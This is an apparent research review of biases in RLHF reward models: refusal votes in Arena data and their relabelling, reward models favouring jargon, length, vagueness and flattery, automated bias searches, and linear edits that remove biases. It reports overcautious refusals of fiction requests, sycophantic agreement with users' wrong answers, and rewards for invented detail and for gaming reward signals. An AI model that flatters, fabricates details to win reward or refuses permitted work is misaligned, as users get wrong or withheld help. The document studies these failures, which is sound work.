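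Other results from the same dataset support this. Answers lose 25 points when they offer cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details. They gain about 20 points when they don't emphasise community ties and 19 when they don't emphasise technology. The dataset's creators had asked the model for answers with diverse values, so many answers presumably forced in a theme, and annotators seem to have disliked most of these digressions.

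Personal values still play some part. The weight on sustainability varied with annotators' politics and country. It averaged −0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.22 between annotators. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one annotator in ten favoured answers that emphasised sustainability.

A reward model trained on these votes could learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, rather than only irrelevant detours. If sustainability is nearly always a detour in the training pairs, both rules predict the votes about equally well, so the data doesn't favour the right one. Suppose someone then asks how to heat an old house with low emissions. A good answer has to discuss sustainability, so a model that had learned the wrong rule would not score it highly.

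Movva and colleagues raise this as a risk but do not test whether a reward model makes the error. A developer could test it by comparing the raters' feature weights with the model's on pairs of answers to questions where sustainability matters. If the weights had opposite signs, the remedy would be to add such pairs to the training data. Deleting the original votes would be a mistake if they correctly record that people dislike irrelevant advice.

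HH-RLHF carries a similar risk. Its annotators disliked expressions of uncertainty, perhaps because many of the answers containing them could have been more helpful. A reward model trained on this data may learn to penalise uncertainty even when the honest answer is that nobody knows.

### Reversing the votes

Movva and colleagues tried to correct the votes against refusals in the Arena data. They ranked the training pairs by how strongly each showed the refusal feature, then swapped the winner and loser in the top-ranked pairs, where one answer refused and the other typically contained the objectionable material. They trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the altered votes and tested it on RewardBench 2.

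With the original votes, the reward model's accuracy on the safety category was 8.9%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model consistently scored wrong answers higher. Accuracy increased as the researchers flipped more labels, reaching 46.2% after 1,000. Scores on other categories, including mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the margin of error of the original model's scores. The 37-point gain is large, but the result is still far below the 88% to 97% that strong reward models score on the safety category.

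The number of flips is small. The votes came from two Arena releases of about 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons, before the researchers removed non-English prompts and those with objectively correct answers. If 100,000 pairs remained, about 8,800 would contain an explicit refusal, and 1,000 flips would affect at most about one in nine of these. Most votes on these pairs would still go against the refusal. The improvement suggests that the reward model learned to treat the most extreme requests differently from the rest, as a good correction should. A single safety score can't confirm this because it doesn't show how the model scores refusals of harmless requests.

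Movva and colleagues also recalculated Arena's ranking of language models with the 1,000 labels reversed. Sixteen of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on the Elo scale, which predicts who would win a comparison. Claude 3.5 Sonnet overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro by gaining 112 points, enough to turn an even contest into a 66% chance of winning. The direction of the changes is more believable than their size. For a model with 5,000 comparisons, a 112-point gain would normally require nearly 800 losses to become wins, so one model would account for most of the reversed labels. Either the models had far fewer comparisons than that, or the rating method is very sensitive to particular votes.

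### Who decides that a vote is mistaken

Arena asks its visitors which answer they prefer, and there is little reason to doubt that the visitors whose votes were reversed preferred the answers they chose. Movva and colleagues call these votes misaligned, but judged by the voters' preferences, the original reward model was right about refusals and relabelling made it wrong. Relabelling replaces the voters' standard with the written safety rules behind RewardBench 2, and the 8.9% measures disagreement with those rules.

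There are good reasons to relabel votes against refusals in some cases. Votes record only what the voter wanted, and a person asking for help with a crime is a poor judge of whether a chatbot should provide it, since the harm falls on someone else.

The printed examples are harder to judge. All four pairs that Movva and colleagues show for this feature involve requests for fiction, and none involves a request for dangerous instructions. One is a cartoon script about a young character's indigestion, which the refusing model called inappropriate because the character was a minor. Another is a mock interview in which the survivor of a plane crash hints at having eaten the other passengers. A third implies a sexual relationship between a woman and her dog. Many companies would forbid at least one of these, but many readers would think it overcautious to refuse to write the interview, and flipping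 labels by rank does not distinguish between such cases.

Ranking by a feature also means that no person reviews each vote. A developer could have a language model review them, but that might bias the result towards refusing. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) found that language models acting as judges rated ethical refusals much more favourably than human users did, but found no such difference for technical refusals. A model asked to find mistaken votes could therefore mark many reasonable objections to refusals as errors.

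A more cautious developer would first write a rule for what the assistant must refuse, then have people check a sample of the votes selected for reversal, and leave the others alone. Another option is to correct what the model has learned instead of the votes. *From Weights to Words* (2026) presents a way to describe in ordinary language what a preference model has learned, and to edit it, which could at least make such decisions visible.

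The choice of rule also affects competition. Kireyev and Vitorino estimate that strict moderation by proprietary models leaves room for weaker open models to compete for users with risky requests. Requiring every company to follow the same moderation policy could strengthen proprietary models' hold on the market.

### From the reward model to the policy

Movva and colleagues tested reward models but did not train a policy on the relabelled votes. Earlier work shows that the original votes can make a policy less safe. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the same language model on different preference datasets and measured its safety with two tests. One checks for toxic text, and the other mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound unsafe.

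| Training | Safety score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 91.8 |
| Direct preference optimisation on Arena votes from 2023 | 67.3 |
| Direct preference optimisation on Arena votes from 2024 | 58.1 |
| Direct preference optimisation on HH-RLHF | 93.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on Arena votes from 2023 | 79.4 |

The last row is the most relevant because it is the only one where the researchers trained a reward model on the votes and then trained the policy against it. Safety fell by 12 points, about half as much as with direct preference optimisation on the same votes. The models are now old, and current developers usually add data meant to preserve safety. But the results agree with the WIMHF analysis for both datasets, since Arena votes lowered safety and HH-RLHF raised it slightly.

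Relabelling the votes would not necessarily restore the policy's safety. Malik and colleagues found that reward models with quite different RewardBench 2 scores could produce almost equally good policies, so a 37-point gain on the benchmark might lead to a much smaller improvement in the policy's behaviour.

Relabelling might also produce a policy that refuses too much. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports an experiment with direct preference optimisation on preference pairs designed to teach a safety policy. The trained model became safer, but its accuracy on a test of unnecessary refusals fell from 91.84% to 80.67%. When the researchers selected the pairs by a more standard method, safety reached 100% and accuracy on that test dropped as low as 51.82%. These pairs did not come from Arena, and 1,000 reversed votes in a large pool would probably have a milder effect. Still, a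 policy trained on those votes would need testing on harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

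## Where people and reward models differ on length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness

WIMHF searches unedited chatbot answers for features, so a feature may lose votes only because it tends to appear alongside something worse. A more direct test is to change one feature of an answer and have both people and reward models compare the two versions. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for length, structure (such as numbered lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness. The reward models favoured long, jargon-filled and vague answers far more often than people did. The researchers then retrained the models against each feature, applying the same correction to every kind of prompt.

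### Making the pairs

A language model that adds jargon to an answer will probably also change other things, such as sentence rhythm. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced this problem with a protocol called RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators). GPT-4o answered a question, then rewrote the answer to add the feature, and finally rewrote that version to remove the feature. The two rewrites form the counterfactual pair, so most side effects of rewriting should appear in both.

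Some pairs still differ in more than the feature being tested. GPT-4o was instructed to make answers longer and change nothing else, but in the study's example about the benefits of exercise, the longer version also recommends 30 minutes a day and mentions jogging and cycling. In the vagueness example, the answers also differ in structure, since the vague one is a series of headed points and the specific one is ordinary prose.

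The questions and the judges also differed between features.

| Feature | Questions | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Length, structure, jargon | 100 single-sentence questions from Arena | Crowdworkers |
| Flattery | 100 generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy | Crowdworkers |
| Vagueness | 78 research questions about language processing, written by people, and 22 similar generated ones | Three of the researchers |

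The crowdworkers lived in the United States or the United Kingdom and had passed a qualifying test for AI tasks. Three people judged each pair and could call it a tie, and the majority decided.

The four reward models had 2, 3, 8 and 27 billion parameters. All were trained on Skywork's 80,000 comparisons, so any bias they share could come from that data. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three commercial language models as judges.

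### Skew and miscalibration

The study defines skew as the share of pairs in which the model scores the version with more of the feature higher. The same share can be calculated for people's majority choices. Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the model and the majority choose differently. (In statistics, the word usually means that predicted probabilities don't match observed frequencies.)

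Suppose that people and a reward model judge 100 pairs that differ in jargon, with these results:

| | People prefer jargon | People prefer plain language |
|---|---|---|
| Model prefers jargon | 12 | 33 |
| Model prefers plain language | 8 | 47 |

The model's skew is 45% and people's is 20%, a gap of 25 points. Miscalibration is larger, at 33 + 8 = 41%, because it adds the 8 pairs in which the model undervalues jargon to the 33 in which it overvalues jargon, while the gap subtracts them. Miscalibration can never be smaller than the gap, but it can be much larger. For example, if a model and a group of people each preferred jargon in half of the pairs, the gap would be zero, but they could still disagree on every pair.

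Neither measure reflects the size of a preference. A score gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 3, though the two would affect a policy trained with a drift penalty very differently.

### What people and reward models preferred

These are the results averaged over the four reward models:

| Feature | People's skew | Reward models' skew | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | below 44% |
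| Structure | about 90% | 89.5% | 12.6% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | above 50% |
| Flattery | about 50% | slightly lower | 40.6% |
| Vagueness | about 20% | about 61% | above 50% |

The people's figure for vagueness and the limit for length can be worked out from the study's averages. The gap between people's and models' skews averaged 20.5 points, or 102.5 points in total over the five features. Length and jargon account for 53 of these, and people and models were close on structure and flattery, so vagueness must account for roughly 40. Average miscalibration was 39.4%, so the figure for length must be less than 44%.

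The gap between people and reward models is largest for vagueness, followed by jargon and length at about 26 points each. Structure has the highest skew but almost no gap. A developer who saw only that the models preferred structured answers nine times in ten might try to correct a preference that people share.

People and reward models have similar overall skews on flattery but often disagree about particular pairs, though much of this disagreement may be noise in the human labels. The published agreement rates imply that all three raters made the same choice in only 19 of the 85 flattery pairs with a majority, and in 14 of the 89 length pairs. Three people choosing at random between two answers would be unanimous a quarter of the time, or in about 21 of the flattery pairs and 22 of the length pairs. The option of a tie makes unanimity rarer. Even so, the majority label for any one of these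 pairs is clearly weak evidence, and even an excellent model would have high miscalibration.

The labels for jargon and vagueness are more reliable, since all the judges agreed on 29 of 91 jargon pairs and 56 of 98 vagueness pairs. The vagueness labels have a different weakness, because the judges were researchers who knew what the study was about.

The jargon result is worse than the gap between the skews suggests. A model that picked the jargon version at random in 47.5% of pairs would disagree with the majority in

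0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209 = 48.5%

of them. The reward models disagreed in more than half. With about 90 pairs the difference from chance means little, but there is no sign that the models could tell when people would want technical language.

The commercial judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had a different weakness, preferring the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. Newer models have replaced all three, but the result is a reason to check a generative reward model for a bias toward flattery even when a conventional one trained on human choices has no such bias.

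### How much the training data explains

To look for the source of these preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork comparisons. Structured answers were chosen over unstructured ones 65.5% of the time, and answers with jargon were chosen over those without it 54.4% of the time.

Even the second imbalance could matter. If jargon were the only feature a reward model could detect, Bradley–Terry training would make it score responses with jargon ln(0.544/0.456) = 0.18 higher. Even this small gap would make the model prefer the jargon version in every counterfactual pair, a skew of 100%. The actual skew was 47.5%, so other differences between the versions, such as clarity, often outweighed any preference for jargon.

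These percentages don't show that the imbalance caused the bias. The original raters may have treated jargon and lists only as signs of expertise and thoroughness. A stronger test would be to train the same starting model on data with and without the imbalance and compare the skews.

The reward models' preference for vagueness is harder to explain this way. Vagueness had about the same correlation with human choices in the training data as in the counterfactual pairs, where people mostly rejected the vague version, so the original raters probably didn't favour vague answers either. The reward models may have given higher scores to the headings and broad coverage that came with vagueness. If so, the pairs partly measured a preference for structure, and people cared more about depth on research questions.

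On the counterfactual pairs, the average correlation between the features and choices was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The researchers describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the model's choices, but the opposite signs are more informative than the ratio. A reward model always picks the same response from a given pair, while human votes are noisy, so the model's correlations would tend to be stronger even if it weighed the features exactly as people do.

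### Correcting the models with counterfactual data

Counterfactual data augmentation adds altered examples to the training data so that a model stops relying on a feature. To correct for jargon, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o label which answers in the Skywork data contained it. They selected pairs where neither answer did and had GPT-4o add jargon to the rejected answer, keeping the chosen answer and the preference label unchanged. They then trained each reward model further on the new pairs.

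They used 1,000 new pairs for length, 1,000 for vagueness and 500 for flattery. For structure and jargon they used 750 each and added 250 ordinary comparisons from Arena, in which the feature occurred about as often as in the original data.

The new labels are plausible, because adding jargon to the worse answer is unlikely to make it the better one. But the feature appears only in losing answers, so these pairs train a model to penalise it, when ignoring it might have been enough. Suppose the chosen answer is better by 1.0 point on other grounds and jargon adds w points to a score, so the score gap is 1.0 − w. At w = 0.5, the model gives the chosen answer a 62% chance of winning, and the pair pushes w down with a gradient of magnitude 0.38. The magnitude falls to 0.27 at w = 0 and 0.12 at w = −1, but the direction never changes. The final weight therefore depends on how long training lasts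 and on any other data in the mix, and there was no other data for length, vagueness and flattery.

On average, miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. The results for single features varied widely (95% intervals in parentheses):

| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | Switches against the majority |
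|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) | 12% |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) | 17% |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) | 39% |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) | 74% |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) | 74% |

The last column is an estimate from the other two. For length, the models switched from the longer to the shorter version in about 15.2 of every 100 pairs. If most people had agreed with every switch, miscalibration would also have fallen by 15.2 points, but it fell by only 3.4. Assuming that no pairs switched from the shorter to the longer version, about 9.3 switches per 100 pairs were towards the majority's choice and 5.9 were away from it.

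The models clearly improved only on vagueness and jargon. They got slightly worse on structure and flattery, which Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute to overcorrection, since even before the correction the models had not favoured these features more than people did. The intervals are wide enough that both declines could be due to chance. Either way, there was little room for improvement on these two features because the models' preferences already matched people's.

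The researchers also trained models on a combined set of 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness. The skew fell to 45.2% for length, about 23% for jargon and 38.5% for vagueness. Miscalibration fell by 3.6, 15.1 and 17.9 points respectively, almost as much as with separate training.

Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed with single corrections and fell by about 0.9% with the combined one. This makes broad damage unlikely, but the benchmark wasn't designed to check whether technical questions still get suitably technical answers.

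### One correction for every kind of prompt

Bharadwaj and colleagues do not break down their results by type of question, although they had some of the information needed to do so. They instructed GPT-4o to record whether each training prompt was technical and whether it asked for a list. The test questions are also narrow. The vagueness results come entirely from research questions, where a vague answer is a failure, but someone who asks for a short overview of a field might be happy with broad statements. The structure results come from single-sentence questions, and people who like lists in those answers may not want one in a letter of condolence.

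Jargon is the clearest case where the right preference could depend on the prompt. GPT-4o was told to write the jargon version for technically proficient readers and the plain version for non-experts. Most of the judges preferred the plain version, which isn't surprising because they were crowdworkers.

Their overall skew of 20.9% would be compatible with opposite preferences in two categories. Suppose that 20% of questions come from specialists, who prefer the jargon version in 70% of pairs, and the rest come from laypeople, who prefer it in 9%. The overall share is 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 21%. Now compare a reward model that prefers jargon at random in 47.5% of pairs with one that a correction has taught always to prefer plain language:

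| | Miscalibration before | Miscalibration after |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople's questions | 48% | 9% |
| Specialists' questions | 51% | 70% |
| All questions | 49% | 21% |

The total improves by 28 points, but the model gets worse for specialists. In the study, the corrected models still preferred jargon in about a fifth of pairs, so any such group would have been affected less. But if a reward model gives jargon the same weight in both categories, changing that weight cannot make the model favor jargon for specialists and penalize it for laypeople.

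The choice of training pairs adds to the risk, because the researchers altered only pairs in which neither answer had the feature. Most answers to a request for a list are presumably lists, so pairs from such requests would rarely be altered. The new pairs would come mainly from prompts that suit prose, and a model trained on them could extend the penalty on lists to prompts where nobody had objected to lists. A more careful correction would include pairs in which the list or the technical answer wins, in proportion to how often people prefer such answers in each category.

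Testing for an opposite error would take more human judgements than the study collected. If a fifth of the 91 usable jargon pairs involved technical questions, people's skew on those 18 pairs would have a margin of error of more than 20 points. Measuring the reward models' skew by category is much easier, since it requires only more rewritten answers.

A different kind of counterfactual data avoids teaching a model that long answers are bad. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) rewrite answers to different lengths while preserving their content. If a reward model prefers a longer answer A to a shorter answer B, but reverses its preference in more than half of the comparisons with rewritten versions, they conclude that length drove the original choice. They cut A to B's length and train the model to prefer B to the shortened A. They also pair A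 with an equally long version whose content is worse, and train the model to prefer A.

The two answers in each of these training pairs are about equally long, so length can't predict the winner. In a simple additive score, training on these pairs would increase the weight on content and leave the weight on length unchanged. Kim and colleagues report less length bias and more concise answers from the policy. But they count every preference for the longer of two equally good answers as bias, even on prompts where people want the longer one.

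Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train policies against their corrected models, and a correction that looks harmless in the scores can have side effects in a policy. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens (word fragments) in an answer. The penalty shortened answers as intended, but it also made their tone more confident and reduced accuracy on open-ended factual questions, though not on a multiple-choice test. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level. The experiment penalized length directly, so counterfactual data might not have the same side effects.

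Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that overcorrects or moves the bias to another feature. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true quality of each answer, because training leads the policy to write different answers. They recommend training policies against the corrected reward model, or using it for best-of-n selection, and then measuring correctness, length, confidence and flattery in the resulting answers. Their definitions average these changes over all prompts, so opposite errors in different categories could cancel out unless a developer calculates the changes separately for each category.

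## Searching current reward models for biases and removing them after training

Bharadwaj and colleagues chose their five features in advance and had to retrain the reward models to correct them. In work from 2026, researchers have language models search for biases that nobody has named, and they edit trained reward models with simple linear algebra, without retraining them. But such an edit applies to every prompt, so it can also remove preferences that raters hold in some prompt categories.

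### A search without a list of features

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) searched for biases in Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led RewardBench 2 at the time. They ran a separate search on each of 20 topics, such as Python debugging, medical advice and emotional support, and wrote a one-line summary of each topic. One language model invented situations that fitted the summary, and another wrote several prompts for each situation.

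The search on a topic then has four steps:

1. Six open language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model reads several scored answers to the same prompt and proposes features that are common among the high-scoring ones. The researchers don't mention biases, so that it doesn't simply list the well-known ones. They also reverse the scores and ask what the apparently bad answers share, which steers it towards unattractive features.
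3. A language model rewrites answers to add each proposed feature while changing as little else as possible. Each original and its rewrite form a counterfactual pair.
4. The search keeps the features that raise the reward model's score most and that a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, likes least. A language model proposes four variations of each survivor, and the testing starts again.

After five rounds, about ten candidates remain. A feature counts as a bias if adding it raises the score on average, but the judge prefers the version with the feature in fewer than half of the pairs.

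The researchers tested the remaining candidates on new prompts with three rewriting models, and removed duplicates and features that people wouldn't mind. This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. On a third set of prompts, 10 of the 17 passed a strict significance test, which required the effect to appear with at least two of the three rewriting models.

Claude is the judge here in place of raters, so the search finds disagreements between a reward model and Claude but can't find a bias that both share. The commercial judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured flattery, so a search with a similar judge could easily miss the same bias in a reward model.

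### Biases on particular kinds of prompt

The reward model's preference for lists differed most clearly between categories. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets, the model favoured bold type but none of the other six formatting features that Wang and colleagues tested. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. This may not be an error, since many people probably want numbered steps in a how-to guide. But it shows that a current reward model can weigh a feature differently for different requests, and that a test on pooled prompts can miss this.

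The 17 candidates were often just as specific. For Python questions, one was a note in each function's documentation listing assumptions and edge cases. For TikTok ideas, another was long paragraphs where short lines would suit the format better. For questions about events that never happened, another was an unsourced quotation from a named official.

The quotation led the researchers to test the broader feature of plausible but false detail about the made-up event. Adding such detail raised the score by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the version with it in only 15.6% of pairs.

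The oddest discovery was that putting three spaces between words raised the score on requests for political opinions. The search began with spelling mistakes because one of the sampled answers contained a typing error. Spelling mistakes lowered the score by 0.40, and repeated words lowered it further. Extra spacing, a later variation, raised it by 0.91, and triple spacing raised it by 0.41. Triple spacing also raised the score on most conversational topics, though not all.

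These two biases would probably affect a policy very differently. With a drift penalty of β = 0.5, the best policy multiplies the odds of triple spacing by e^(0.41/0.5), or 2.3, and the odds of invented detail by e^(2.52/0.5), or about 150. Suppose, hypothetically, that the starting model used triple spacing in one answer in a million and invented details in 1% of its answers about made-up events. The trained policy would then use triple spacing in about two answers in a million, but invent details in about 61% of its answers about made-up events. This is why a developer should check how often a policy already produces a feature before deciding which bias to fix.

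The triple-spacing example also shows the value of refining candidates, because the initial idea was wrong. Wang and colleagues compared three versions of the search, each with 320 candidates. The version with five rounds of refinement did best and the version with a single round did worst, but they ran each version only once.

They also planted artificial biases in a reward model to see what the search would miss. The proposal step worked best when some of the sampled answers had a feature and others didn't. If none of the sampled answers have a feature, it can only turn up later, as a variation on something else. The 13 topics without a result may therefore still have biases.

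### Measuring five known biases

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for biases they had specified in advance: the Skywork model that Wang and colleagues had searched for biases, two other Skywork models built on Qwen3, an 8-billion-parameter model from the research institute AllenAI, and an older model based on DeBERTa. Most of their questions had known answers, so they could check whether a bias made a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a right one.

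To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues paired wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, about 184 words long, with correct ones of either 171 or 477 words. The DeBERTa model chose the correct solution 49.5% of the time when it was short and 83.7% when it was long, so it was mostly rewarding length. Lengthening the correct solution reduced the accuracy of the four newer models by 7.5 to 25 points, which shows the opposite bias. Fein and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected when curating training data to remove the preference for length. For general questions, Bharadwaj and colleagues had found that their reward models preferred long answers, so a developer can't assume that length bias always has the same direction.

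To test for overconfidence, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. Adding this phrase to correct answers reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6 points across the five models. When both answers were wrong, the models usually preferred the one that expressed no uncertainty, although admitting uncertainty would be better.

In the sycophancy test, the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model otherwise got right. The models preferred the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases. When the user suggested the correct answer, the two 8-billion-parameter models from Skywork and AllenAI that did best preferred it at least 96% of the time, but the DeBERTa model did so only 60% of the time.

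Position bias varied widely between sets of questions. Fein and colleagues listed four possible answers in the prompt and moved the correct one from first to last. This changed the accuracy of Skywork's Llama-based model by 24 points on school mathematics, 1.8 points on MMLU (a test of academic knowledge), and zero points on a set of reasoning tasks.

The researchers used ten language models and 4,800 answers to look for a bias towards particular models' writing styles. For each answer, they calculated how much more predictable it was to one language model than to the others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but some were between 0.2 and 0.4, positive or negative. Part of the correlation could reflect quality, since some language models write better answers than others.

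### Removing a direction from the representation

A reward model's final internal state is a long list of numbers, h, and its score is typically r = w·h, where w is a list of fixed weights. To remove a bias, Fein and colleagues first average h over answers with the feature, such as long correct solutions, and subtract the average over answers without it. They scale the difference to length one and call it p. The edit then removes the part of h that lies along p:

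h′ = h − (p·h)p.

The new score no longer changes with movement along p. This needs no retraining. For most datasets, the researchers built p from about 500 questions. The table below gives results before and after separate edits for length and hedging.

| Reward model | Accuracy with a short correct answer | Accuracy with a long correct answer | Accuracy points lost to hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
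| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 | 27.1 → 0.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 | 23.1 → 1.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 | 30.6 → −1.5 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 | 22.6 → 0.5 |
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 | 9.4 → −3.6 |

The length edit recovered most of the lost accuracy in three of the four newer models and little in the fourth. The DeBERTa model's accuracy fell to roughly chance, because it could not recognise correct solutions without relying on length.

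The hedging edit has a drawback that the last column doesn't show. On MMLU questions that Skywork's Llama-based model ranked correctly, the edit reduced how often it preferred the direct correct answer to the hedged one from 99.7% to 65.4%. On questions it ranked wrongly, the preference for the direct version fell from 98.6% to 33.7%. The edited model therefore rewards hedging more where it is mistaken, as it should, but it also favours needless hedging on about a third of the questions it gets right.

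Position bias was harder to remove. The edit cut the first-to-last difference on mathematics from 37 points to 9 in the DeBERTa model, but only from 24 to 19 in Skywork's Llama-based model.

The edit didn't work for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. To see how this can happen, suppose h contains only correctness and agreement with the user, each 0 or 1, and the weights are w = (1.0, 0.5). The right answer then scores 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 points higher than a wrong one when the user suggests the wrong answer, and 1.5 points higher when the user suggests the right one.

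If p points purely along agreement, at (0, 1), the edit leaves weights of (1.0, 0), and the right answer leads by 1.0 in both cases. But suppose the model represents agreeing and being right in overlapping ways, so that p comes out as (0.6, 0.8). The edit then leaves weights of

(1.0, 0.5) − 1.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.3).

The right answer's lead rises slightly to 0.7 when the user is wrong, but falls from 1.5 to 0.1 when the user is right. The edit removed much of the model's sensitivity to correctness along with the sycophancy.

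Fein and colleagues call a bias simple if this kind of edit works and complex if it doesn't, which can depend on the reward model. They also edited out preferences for labels such as "confidence: high". In Skywork's Qwen-based 8B model, this raised the correlation between the preferred confidence label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. In the Llama-based model, it reduced the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, presumably because the same direction held useful information about the model's knowledge. Removing only half of the component along that direction left the correlation at 0.35.

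Combining the edits lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%, and the researchers could rule out an average loss of more than 5 percentage points. There could still be a large loss in one category. Combining the edits for length, position and hedging also reduced the average score gap between right and wrong answers in Skywork's Qwen-based 8B model from 10.7 points to 5.5. In training with a drift penalty, halving every gap has the same effect as doubling the penalty's weight, β, so a developer would need to readjust β after the edit.

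In best-of-n selection from 64 mathematics solutions, a length edit reduced the average size of the within-prompt correlation between score and length from 0.076 to 0.007, but accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Removing a measurable bias can make little difference to the answers users see.

### RewardHackBench and the HARVE edit

In professional work, an answer can look authoritative and still be legally wrong. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench to test whether reward models detect such flaws. Of its 1,203 pairs of good and flawed answers, 784 concern law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers, GPT-5-mini added one kind of flaw to each good answer, and three law students reviewed the results. The flawed answers are almost exactly as long as the good ones. The other 419 pairs are general requests from an existing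 benchmark.

Eight open reward models judged 967 of the pairs. The averages below give each model equal weight.

| Flaw | Average accuracy | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| **Professional** | **77%** | **66–83%** |
| Invented sources | 77% | 34–98% |
| Legal jargon without substance | 78% | 61–87% |
| Irrelevant citations | 71% | 46–96% |
| Part of a legal test missing | 62% | 46–79% |
| Burden of proof reversed | 97% | 87–100% |
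| Reasoning bent towards the user's wishes | 84% | 51–99% |
| Disclaimers instead of an answer | 87% | 64–99% |
| Necessary caveats removed | 60% | 21–77% |
| **General** | **73%** | **58–89%** |
| Answer to a similar but different prompt | 67% | 45–90% |
| Answer to an altered instruction | 68% | 43–96% |
| Confident factual errors | 72% | 62–81% |
| Naturally occurring errors | 90% | 88–95% |
| Hand-made distractors | 66% | 43–87% |

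The kind of flaw affects accuracy more than the domain does. Five models scored 6 to 22 points higher on the professional pairs than on the general ones, but GRM scored 66% on the professional pairs and 85% on the general ones. Many of the general pairs came from sets designed to mislead evaluators, so the averages don't show that law is easier to judge.

Missing caveats caused the worst failures, which fits the bias against hedging that Fein and colleagues found. But "correct" here means correct in a lawyer's view, and ordinary raters might also prefer the version without caveats.

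HARVE is the accompanying correction. For each reward model, Liu and colleagues took the three or four professional flaws it handled worst in a training set of 157 pairs. They kept only the pairs in which the model had preferred the flawed answer, and averaged the change in h from good answer to flawed answer for each flaw. They then removed these directions from the weights w. For a single direction at full strength, this gives the same scores as the edit by Fein and colleagues, because

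w·(h − (p·h)p) = (w − (w·p)p)·h.

HARVE often subtracts 1.1 to 2.5 times the component along these directions. At a strength of 1.25, a preference of +1 along a direction becomes −0.25, so the edited model slightly penalises what it used to reward.

Average accuracy on the targeted flaws rose from 62% to 86%, compared with 70% after light fine-tuning on the same pairs mixed with five times as many ordinary comparisons. The gain on new pairs is more impressive because some directions came from as few as three pairs. Average accuracy on the other flaws rose only from 80% to 81%. The paper reports improvements on these other flaws for all eight models, but its table shows drops of 0.4 to 1.9 points for three of them.

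Results on the hard part of RM-Bench differed much more by category. For GRM, accuracy rose from 32% to 64% on chat but fell from 36% to 29% on mathematics. For the smallest Skywork model, it rose from 26% to 50% on chat but fell from 44% to 37% on code. Land and Bikel flagged many of these chat labels as probably wrong, so an edit that turns a model against detailed, polished answers could raise the chat score partly by matching faulty labels.

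### What each method can find unaided

The search by Wang and colleagues needs the least guidance. It requires a list of topics, but can find any feature that a language model can name and add to an answer, provided that the judge marks answers down for it. HARVE needs pairs of answers in which someone already knows which is better, though nobody has to explain why the reward model scores the flawed answer highly. The edits by Fein and colleagues need a named bias and pairs that isolate it.

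All three methods examine the content of answers, so they could easily miss a reward model's reliance on how a dataset was collected. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for this reliance in PRISM and Community Alignment. They trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model 25 times on different groups of participants, so that each participant's comparisons were included in 20 runs and left out of 5. They measured memorisation as the average probability the model gives to a participant's choice when trained on it, minus the average when that choice was left out. If these averages are 0.9 and 0.4, the memorisation score is 0.5.

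In PRISM, the identity of the language models that wrote the answers was one of the strongest predictors of memorisation. The reward model favoured some models' answers even in comparisons it hadn't seen, and it memorised the cases where raters chose otherwise. Favouring certain models could work well within PRISM, where some of the 21 models were better, but fail on answers from a new model.

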